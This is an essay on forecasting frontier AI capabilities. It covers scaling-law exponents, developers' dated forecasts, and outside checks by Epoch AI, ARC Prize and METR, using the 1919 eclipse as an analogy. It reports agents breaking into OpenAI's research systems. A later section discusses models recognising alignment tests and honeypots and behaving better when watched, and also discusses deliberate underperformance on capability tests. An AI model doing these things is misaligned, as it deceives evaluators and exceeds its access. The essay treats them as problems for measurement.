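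*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) explains why scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. Loss depends on the probability that a model gives to the right answer, but the score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. If a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.20 to 0.30 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.10 to 0.35, its loss on that question improves and its answer becomes incorrect. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict how the probability of each option changes.

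More recent work has extended the fits to other kinds of task. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) covers tests in which a model must write out a solution, as in HumanEval. It compares three ways of predicting the success of the model trained with the most computing power from models trained with less, and all three did about equally well. When the predictions used computing power alone, however, the fitted constants were stable only over roughly the last hundredfold increase in computing power, a shorter range than OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for HumanEval. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) adds the amount of relevant text supplied with each question as a variable, and reports good predictions for arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation.

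These studies tested models that already existed, so they show what a careful forecaster could have achieved. They mostly cover base models, and a developer's later reinforcement learning can change the scores a great deal. On this evidence, an outsider should trust forecasts of loss most, forecasts of average scores less, and forecasts of single-task scores least.

### A published rule and two corrections

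Developers also have to decide how to divide their computing power between a larger model and more training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Training a standard language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token of text, so with a fixed amount of computing power, a larger model has to be trained on less text.

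Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) proposed an answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, the first author, is now at Anthropic, and Dario Amodei, a co-author, is Anthropic's chief executive. They trained models of up to about 1.5 billion parameters and concluded that the best model size grows as training compute, C, to the power 0.73. A developer who gets more computing power should therefore use most of the increase to train a bigger model. OpenAI's GPT-3, also from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two for each parameter.

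Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at Google's DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that developers had been making their models too large. They trained more than 400 models and estimated the exponent in three ways, obtaining 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. They concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. They then built the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, using about as much computing power as DeepMind had used for the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but more than four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with Gopher's 60 per cent.

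The second correction came from outside the large companies. DeepMind's third estimate came from a formula relating loss to model size and amount of text, but the company had not released the measurements behind it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), of the research institute Epoch AI, recovered more than 200 of them from a graph in DeepMind's paper, using the position and colour of each dot in the image file to work out each model's size, computing power and loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, they showed that the published formula did not fit these points and that the stated uncertainty was far too small. DeepMind had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that this precision would have taken more than 600,000 training runs, and the DeepMind team had probably done fewer than 500.

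Their own fit gave 0.51, in line with DeepMind's other two estimates. A DeepMind co-author acknowledged the problem and traced it to the fitting software, which had stopped before reaching the best values. For the computing power used to train Chinchilla, the original formula gives an optimal model size of about 40 billion parameters. The corrected formula gives about 72 billion, very close to the size of the model DeepMind built.

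The table shows what each exponent would mean for a developer with a thousand times more computing power.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent for model size | Growth in model size | Growth in training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 155 times | 6 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, first method | 0.50 | 32 times | 32 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, third method | 0.46 | 24 times | 42 times |
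| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.51 | 34 times | 30 times |

This somewhat resembles the eclipse story. OpenAI published a definite number with its reasoning, as Einstein did in 1911, and the number was wrong. Publication allowed a competitor to find the mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues did much the same job as Henry Norris Russell, who repeated the calculation for the 4-inch telescope at Sobral, but they had to measure dots on a graph, while Russell could use star positions that the astronomers had printed.

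Einstein doubled his figure in 1915 because he had a better theory, before anyone had measured the deflection, whereas DeepMind changed the scaling-law exponent because it had new data. A well-established deflection of 1.2 arcseconds would have refuted general relativity, but changing the exponent from 0.73 to 0.50 did not refute the idea of a scaling law, because the exponent was always fitted to data. Nobody had quite the same role as the 1919 astronomers. The team that proposed the new exponent also trained and tested Chinchilla, and the outsiders who checked the analysis did not train a large model of their own. The original error also had greater consequences than Einstein's, because companies built models using the faulty rule before anyone had corrected it.

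DeepMind's correction of that error has held up better than its explanation of the cause, which researchers have since revised. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to OpenAI's schedule for the learning rate, the size of the adjustments made to a model during training. Pearce and Song (2024) found that most of the discrepancy arose because OpenAI left some parameters out of its count and worked with small models. Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced the shift by changing three other details of the counting and training, and found that the schedule was not essential.

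The exponent also depends on the training text. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it obtained values of 0.45, 0.52 and 0.58 from three different data sets. Developers may also choose a model smaller than the best size for training, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Meta trained the smallest version of its Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundred times as many per parameter as Chinchilla. A scaling rule of this kind is more like an engineering guideline than a universal law, so its users need to know which methods, data and purpose it depends on.

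### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on AI policy. On its website, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". In the submission itself, Anthropic (2025) wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The website forecast fails if there is no powerful AI by the spring of 2027. Even a long delay would not clearly refute the forecast in the submission, because it only describes how early such systems might arrive.

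Anthropic described powerful AI as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could use every interface available to a person working at a computer. It would also work through complex tasks alone for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

These are descriptions rather than tests, so two fair-minded judges could disagree about whether a system meets them. AI models have already produced groundbreaking mathematics, but a judge would still have to decide how many disciplines count as "most", and whether proving a theorem is equivalent to a Nobel laureate's work in biology. A system that needed human help might still qualify, since the description allows it to ask questions as a capable employee would. Eddington had a much easier task in 1918, when he wrote down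 what each possible deflection would mean. As of December 2026, the period Anthropic named has only just begun, so nobody can yet mark the forecast as right or wrong.

### The research intern of September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements".

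OpenAI defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The original plan also described the intern as running on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, but this definition omits that condition. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result.

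Much of the evidence concerned how heavily OpenAI's staff used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the 3.1 days as more than three days of research output. This is an overstatement, because OpenAI counted the time agents spent running, and an agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful.

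The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI reported that agents succeeded more often in July than in January on tasks of several levels of difficulty. But it used another AI system to classify the outcomes and excluded uncertain ones. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI acknowledged that its measurements were preliminary and that high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

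The announcement may well be correct, because the definition allows for human direction. An outside judge would want to know the success rate on tasks that take a few days, what counts as direction, and whether OpenAI settled the definition before looking at the results. Altman's hedge gave the company an advantage. If the intern had been late, he could have said he had only called it plausible, but when it appeared, OpenAI counted the goal as met.

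### An avalanche in 2027

Jakub Pachocki made a weaker claim in November 2026. According to overfeed.news, he wrote in a post that OpenAI "could conceivably" see an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. He did not say how many advances make an avalanche or how much they would lower the loss. Because he said only that this could conceivably happen, the number of advances in 2027 could not refute his claim and would do little to confirm it.

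In his other forecast, he wrote that readers should expect further transformative capabilities as loss enters the range from about 0.68 to 0.7. He put numbers on the loss but not on the capabilities, and he gave no date. The timing depends heavily on which trend is used. The lines that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's figures fall by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Loss would take almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

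### Scoring forecasts that people can settle

Forecasts about AI can be specific enough to check against results. Epoch AI compared the results of several benchmarks in 2025 with predictions from a survey. The survey named each test in advance, so respondents could not later choose a more favourable one. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, the median prediction was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7 per cent. On OSWorld, which tests simple tasks on a computer, the median prediction was 60 per cent and the best result was 72.6 per cent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

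Even these forecasts need someone to maintain the record. Epoch AI first gave the OSWorld result as 66.3 per cent, then corrected it after publication, which doubled the median forecast's error. Epoch AI had judged the median fairly close before it made the correction. Readers can see this because Epoch AI published the forecast, both versions of the result and a note about the change.

### When the forecaster builds the result

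An AI developer can make a result match its forecast, whereas Einstein could not make the Sun bend light by 1.75 arcseconds. In the invented example of the small runs, the planned model would end with a loss of 1.52. If the company had promised 1.50, it could reach that figure by using about 63 per cent more computing power. It could also hold back a disappointing model and give the expected name to the next one, or train more on tasks that resemble a benchmark.

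None of this need be dishonest. A builder who says a house will be ready in June is stating a plan as well as making a forecast, and can fairly bring in extra workers in May to meet the date. But finishing on time then shows mainly that the builder had enough money and determination. Einstein's success was evidence about gravity because neither he nor the astronomers could affect the deflection of starlight. OpenAI's intern is evidence that the company can reach a goal it cares about, and weaker evidence that anyone understood in 2025 how AI research would develop.

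A developer can also prevent a forecast from coming true. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had broken into its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In August it imposed further restrictions on its new model, Astra. OpenAI reported that the computing power used for Astra-class models then fell by 59 per cent in a week, and that other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Anyone who had forecast Astra's progress from the earlier trend would have been wrong because of a management decision, however well they understood the technology.

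More decisions of this kind may follow. Pachocki wrote in September that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and in a November post he proposed limits on loss that all developers would share. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. If the companies agreed on a limit of 0.72, the outcome could be excellent for safety, but his forecast about the range from 0.68 to 0.7 might go untested for years.

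A miss is harder to explain away when the forecast states its conditions. The formula L(C) predicts a loss for any amount of computing power, so using more lowers the predicted loss as well as the actual one. The company that used 63 per cent more computing power to reach 1.50 would only have matched its curve, and if it had still ended at 1.52 it would have missed. To make that comparison, outsiders need to know how much more computing power the large run used than the small ones, and for GPT-4 their only source for that figure is OpenAI.

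A dated forecast could include a budget in the same way, specifying an ability, a date, the most computing power the developer may use and the amount of human help allowed. Altman's original description of the intern included a rough computing budget of hundreds of thousands of processors. If OpenAI had fixed that figure and a limit on human interventions in October 2025, an outsider with access to the company's records could have judged in September whether the intern had met the goal within those limits.

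## What outside evaluators have been able to measure

Outsiders have checked developers' figures with very different degrees of access. With the least access, they run a released model on their own test. With the most, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. Nearly all of these checks measure a model's current abilities or a company's current pace, so they are more like remeasuring the Sobral plates than testing a prediction.

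### A released model on an outside test

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a reasoning model it had not yet released, had solved just over 25 per cent of the FrontierMath problems. No earlier model had solved more than about 2 per cent. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released o3 in April 2025 and published a score of about 10 per cent.

The gap is too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI's score of 25 per cent, probably measured on 180 problems, has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Epoch AI's score of 10 per cent on 290 problems has a standard error of about 2 points. The 15-point difference between the scores is about four times their combined standard error.

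But the two organisations had measured slightly different things. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have allowed the model more computing per problem or run it with better supporting software, and that the different sets of problems might also matter. OpenAI also told ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs another series of reasoning tests, that the o3 it released was a different model from the one tested in December. OpenAI's original chart included a lower score, for a more modest setting, that roughly matched Epoch AI's. The company's headline figure may well have been accurate, but it was for a model and a setting that customers did not get.

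This check was also less independent than it looks, because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and held most of its problems and solutions. Einstein had no such role in funding the 1919 expeditions or holding their data.

ARC Prize handled the problem of settings better in November 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. It verified a score of 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 per cent with its standard setup. The setup is the software that controls what the model receives at each move and what it can keep for later. Because ARC Prize verified both scores, readers can see that the setup accounts for about 30 points. The standard score is better for comparing companies, while the adapted score better shows what the model can do for someone who carefully tailors the setup to it.

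Even an accurate score may be a poor guide to practical work. METR's *Notes* (2026), a collection of short research updates, includes a study of code that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. About half of the code that passed its automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. METR also tests public models itself, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and combines the results in an index called the MCI. According to the report's full title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

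### OpenAI's loss record, analysed again

When OpenAI published its loss record, outsiders had 13 numbers but no base models to run. Cotra and Denain fitted a line with one bend to the figures, excluding an unreleased internal model. They found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the first three and a quarter years and by about 0.12 in the next nine months.

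A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it has four adjustable quantities (a starting level, two slopes and the date of the bend) instead of two. With so few points, the exact ratio of seven between the slopes deserves little weight, but the change itself is easier to believe. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have similar losses, and that the improvement starts with GPT-5.3.

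The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might come from the way OpenAI measured it. One possible cause is a change that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o in 2024 to how its software splits text into tokens. If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer on OpenAI's code, the model would have fewer but harder tokens to predict, and a loss of 0.86 would appear as 0.90. That would hide a fall of 0.04, more than half of the 0.07 that the fitted line shows for the whole period before February 2026. OpenAI may have corrected for this. Even if it did not, the change could only make the early years look too flat, and could not have produced the steep fall two years later. Another possible cause is the test text, which OpenAI admits is small and which might therefore happen to suit the newer models.

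Even if the fall is real, people disagree about its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later by gw's estimate, which leaves enough time for another large training run of three or four months. gw is not certain of this explanation, but thinks METR should have treated it as the leading one.

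gw's explanation has a testable consequence. If OpenAI was using up a backlog, the fall should slow once the backlog has gone. If AI systems are now finding better training methods faster than people did, it should continue or get steeper. OpenAI's losses in 2027 would help to decide between the two, especially if the company also revealed how much computing power each model took. Raschka asked for exactly that graph in November, with computing power in place of the date. Without it, an outsider cannot tell whether a model improved because OpenAI spent more or because it had learned to train better.

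OpenAI's loss shows a break in the trend, but tests of finished models show no matching break in METR's MCI or the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public index of benchmark scores. METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Models can often improve an answer by writing more before they give it, and some gain more from this than others. Two models could therefore differ widely in loss but have similar scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its main research.

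Loss also fails to reflect improvements made after pretraining. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared models whose loss anyone can measure because their developers publish the weights, the numbers adjusted in training. Among reasoning models with the same base-model loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about half as fast as for the best open models generally, with a 95 per cent interval from 35 to 75 per cent. The result held whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture. He is unsure whether it applies to the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic, where outsiders cannot repeat the measurement. If it does, an evaluator who sees only the loss record will miss about half the progress.

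### Why Anthropic's curve cannot be laid over OpenAI's

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December. Kaplan shows it next to OpenAI's, on a separate chart, and loss falls over time on both. Readers cannot tell from the figures which company is ahead.

*Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that the first obstacle is tokens, because a model's loss per token depends on how its software splits the text. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 200. If the first company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens, its model has a loss of 0.80 per token. If the second company's software splits it into 200 tokens, its model has a loss of 1.00 per token, which looks worse even though it predicted the passage just as well.

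Dividing by the number of characters removes this difference and gives 0.20 for both models. But the two companies would also have to use the same text, because some text is much easier to predict than other text, and OpenAI used private code that Anthropic does not have. Even the slopes are hard to compare, because a given improvement in a model may lower its loss by different amounts on different texts. Outsiders can reasonably compare the shapes of the curves, such as whether and when each one bends, but they cannot verify the individual points, because each company measured its own models.

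### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's evaluators had much more to examine at Anthropic, where they worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

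METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. It therefore relied heavily on scores that Anthropic had recorded. In the 1919 analogy, Anthropic took the photographs, and METR could study the plates and question the observers.

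The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places people and questions on one scale. For AI models, the relationship has roughly this form:

share of a benchmark solved = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Software finds the values that best fit all the available results, so a model does not need a score on every benchmark. Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty solves 50 per cent of the benchmark, and one that is 10 points stronger solves 73 per cent. But going from 50 to 60 points above the difficulty only raises the score from 99.3 to 99.8 per cent. An easy benchmark is therefore almost useless for measuring strong models, and the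 index needs a steady supply of harder benchmarks.

According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of the method, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few results link them to Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with public ones.

METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). The newer trend is about 29 points a year, so the older one was about 15. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of about 1.7. Mowshowitz explains that the figure rose when METR included recent internal models (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). He adds that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that ability had jumped once, with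 no lasting change of pace.

Mowshowitz also observes that the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Dyson described the eclipse result as contrary to his expectations. Both results are a little more credible because the people who reported them had not expected them.

On a logarithmic scale, which suits ratios, 1.9 is about four standard deviations from 1, the value for no acceleration. That is not far below the separation of 4.9 for the 4-inch telescope at Sobral. But the interval covers only the scatter in the data under one method of analysis. METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices, much as a different scale would have changed Eddington's result from Principe. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

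One of those choices was whose models to include. When the calculation included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A reader told only "about twice as fast" would not know how much the estimate depends on which models are included.

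Because METR published a graph of the index, other people could also work with the data. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) presents several versions of the graph, redrawn with one of Anthropic's models. dprkay found that the points also fit a single large jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of larger models, combined with a pace 1.63 times the earlier one. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, but it attributes less of the increase to a lasting change of pace.

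Another objection is that AI assistance may not have caused the doubling. METR guessed that it accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had contributed in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models had already gone through a similar doubling in 2024. That doubling came with reasoning models, which developers train by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's pace has doubled once, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

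Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. That test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. An index built mainly from tasks that companies train for could therefore show faster progress than one built from other tasks.

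I don't think this refutes METR. nostalgebraist's explanation fits the timing of the first change well, but METR's guess of 80 per cent is about the current pace, and it drew on evidence Anthropic did not let it publish. Outsiders cannot properly weigh the two explanations with the graph alone.

### Almost two, or about two

METR also reviewed Anthropic's conclusions from this kind of evidence. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) noted that the company had become less confident in this estimate because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning the newest models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement.

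*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's public report with a less definite private version that the company showed METR. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

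The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

No available instrument could have settled whether the indicator had crossed the threshold of 2. If the indicator was about as uncertain as METR's estimate of 1.9, its value of 1.97 was about a tenth of a standard deviation from the threshold. Even Eddington's plates from Principe had a separation of 2.0 standard deviations. When a measurement falls this close to a threshold, the outcome depends on the burden of proof. Anthropic treated the threshold as uncrossed until the evidence showed otherwise, while METR asked whether the evidence could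 rule out a crossing.

Anthropic and METR also made different comparisons. Anthropic's statement compared its research with what it would have achieved without AI, while METR's figure of 1.9 compared Anthropic's present pace with its past pace. The pace could have risen for reasons other than AI. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and AI multiplies it by about 1.6. With the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives about 2.1. Anthropic could therefore be improving its models twice as fast as before without AI having doubled the speed of its research. AP (2026) led its story with the finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. That opening left out METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, and a reader could easily take it as a measure of how much AI had sped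 up Anthropic's research.

In July, Thomas Kwa of METR had used public information to examine the factor of two. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a piece listed in *Notes*, Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant individual researchers were more than twice as productive. His estimate concerns individual researchers and coding agents, so the company as a whole could have gained less, for instance if a shortage of processors delayed its experiments.

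An earlier review, METR (2026), examined Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It thought the report's staff survey was too small and too coarse to show much. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, a mistake an outsider could find only by seeing the individual answers.

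### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it detects that someone is testing it, whereas starlight passes the Sun the same way whether or not anyone photographs it. This possibility weakens every test of a model's behaviour, even when the tester is independent.

Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor measured part of the problem in November 2026, in work that also appears in *Notes*. They had AI agents explore 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as it should) and 36 of capability (what it can do). Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds. The models often identified surroundings that looked fake, or tasks that were honeypots, meaning deliberate temptations to misbehave.

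A simple calculation shows what this could do to a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of real situations, recognises a share r of the tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then

measured rate = 4 per cent × (1 − r)

Suppose a model misbehaves 4 per cent of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it always behaves well. If it recognises 25 per cent of the tests, the evaluator measures 3 per cent. If the next model has the same real rate but recognises 75 per cent of the tests, the evaluator measures 1 per cent, and a graph of the two models shows misbehaviour falling by two-thirds. Running more tests makes the 1 per cent figure more precise but no closer to 4 per cent. Averaging could not remove the error from the mirror at Sobral for the same reason, because the mirror affected every plate in the same direction.

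These numbers are invented, and a model that recognises a test may not act on that knowledge. Girit, Hariharan and Shor studied whether models could recognise the tests, not how much their behaviour changed. But an evaluator who does not know r cannot calculate the real rate from the measured one.

The problem is smaller for capability tests, where a model usually has to do its best to score well. A model could still fail on purpose if it recognised a test whose result might lead to restrictions on it, so METR looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in GPT-5. Pretraining loss is probably affected least, because a base model assigns probabilities to a fixed text and has little opportunity to behave differently for a test. But outsiders have not measured pretraining loss for OpenAI's or Anthropic's recent models, and it is the least informative about how those models behave.

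### Which of these checks tested a prediction

None of the developers' figures in these cases came from a theory that fixed the number in advance, so they all lack the first feature of the eclipse test, but they differ on the other four.

| | Figure on record first | Values far enough apart to distinguish | Who measured | Data published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on FrontierMath | Yes, by four months | Yes, 25 and 10 per cent | Epoch AI, with a benchmark OpenAI had funded | Scores, but few of the problems |
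| GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | No forecast | Yes, between the two setups | ARC Prize | Scores for both setups |
| OpenAI's loss record | No forecast | Yes for a change of pace, no for its cause | OpenAI; METR analysed the figures | The losses, but not the test text |
| Anthropic's pace | An earlier estimate of 1.7 | Yes for 1 and 1.9, no for 1.7 and 1.9 | Anthropic; METR analysed the figures | A graph, but not most of the key evidence |
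| Anthropic's threshold | Yes, "not yet by a factor of 2" | No | Anthropic; METR analysed the figures | In part |

More access did not always give evaluators more independence. Epoch AI and ARC Prize ran the tests themselves but could test only what the companies let them run. METR saw far more at Anthropic but depended on the company for nearly all of what it saw. That access let METR ask a more important question, about the speed of the whole company, but no outside test exists for it.

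The second column needs careful reading. OpenAI's 25 per cent was on record before Epoch AI's measurement, but it was the result of a test OpenAI had already run, not a forecast. When an outsider gets a different result, the company may have made a mistake, chosen favourable conditions or changed the model. None of these explanations shows whether the company understands how its models will develop, which can only be tested by comparing a forecast with what happened later.

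In 2023, OpenAI compared a forecast of GPT-4's loss with the measured loss, but it produced the forecast, the model and the measurement itself. Epoch AI scored survey forecasts independently of the developers, but those forecasts came from the survey's respondents, not from the developers.

Anthropic's internal forecasts offer a better opportunity to check a developer's predictions. METR's list of the material Anthropic made available, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. METR's staff therefore saw the predictions before the result was known, which Epoch AI and ARC Prize did not. If they can see the same metrics once the model is ready, they can judge how accurate Anthropic was. They would still rely on Anthropic to train the model as planned and measure it correctly, unless they could also run the tests themselves.

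## What commercial secrecy takes away from a check

Readers of METR's report cannot see the forecasts that Anthropic showed its evaluators, and may never learn whether they came true. The astronomers of 1919 withheld nothing comparable. Dyson and his colleagues printed every star position from the telescope they relied on, and any observatory with a suitable telescope could photograph the stars at the next eclipse. AI developers withhold forecasts, models, test material and evidence, and withholding each one weakens a check in a different way.

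### Forecasts that come true in private

When a company publishes only those private forecasts that came true, readers lose evidence about how good its forecasting method is. Suppose a good method is right 80 per cent of the time and a poor one 30 per cent. If the company publishes a single forecast in advance, that forecast is 2.7 times as likely to come true with the good method as with the poor one. If it instead makes ten unrelated forecasts in private and afterwards publishes one that came true, readers learn almost nothing about the method, because even the poor one produces at least one success about 97 per cent of the time.

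If the company had published all ten predictions in advance and eight had come true, the record would be about 200 times as likely with the good method as without it, despite the two misses. A company with a good method therefore gains by showing its misses, provided readers can tell it has shown all of them.

Lick Observatory didn't publish its result from 1918, but Campbell had mentioned the plates at a public meeting and other astronomers knew they existed. Outsiders usually don't know how many forecasts an AI developer has made, so unpublished forecasts leave a larger gap in the record.

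### Models that stay inside the company

Epoch AI could test OpenAI's o3 only after OpenAI released it. If a company forecasts a model's abilities and then keeps the model for its own use, most outsiders can never check the forecast against the model.

Unreleased models also distort the trend among released ones. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the speedup in progress is visible only when one counts the stronger models that companies have not released. A growing delay before release could produce this effect. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal index has lately risen by about 29 points a year, up from about 15. Suppose a company released each model immediately at the start of a year, but was holding each one back for six months by the end. Its public models would show only the first six months of progress, about 15 points, so the public trend would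 not show the doubling.

Companies may have good reasons to hold a model back. UK Parliament's *USA* (2026) records a question from David Reed, a Conservative MP, about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model. Chris Elmore, who answered for the government, said that Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before companies deploy them. A government body can therefore examine a model the public has not seen. But readers can't compare that model with a forecast unless the institute or the company publishes the results.

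### Test material that publication would spoil

OpenAI has a scientific reason as well as a commercial one to keep its test code private, since later models might train on the code if it were public. The same risk applies to Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems. Astronomers don't have this problem, because publishing star positions doesn't change them.

When a developer keeps its test text secret, outsiders can't tell whether the text is typical, or whether the developer tried several texts and chose the one that gave the neatest curve. They also can't look for copies of the text in the training data. The scientific reason for secrecy ends once the developer stops using the text, but the commercial reason may remain, because the text may be part of the company's own software.

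### A report without most of its evidence

In METR's November assessment of Anthropic, the evaluators saw evidence that readers could not. Under the assessment's terms, Anthropic could require METR to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether a finding depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative about risk. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information.

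Readers of the 1920 eclipse report had to trust that the Greenwich staff had measured the plates honestly, but they could redo the rest of the calculation for the best telescope, as Russell did. Readers of METR's report also have to trust METR's judgement, which mattered a good deal because two competent people could have read the same files and disagreed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

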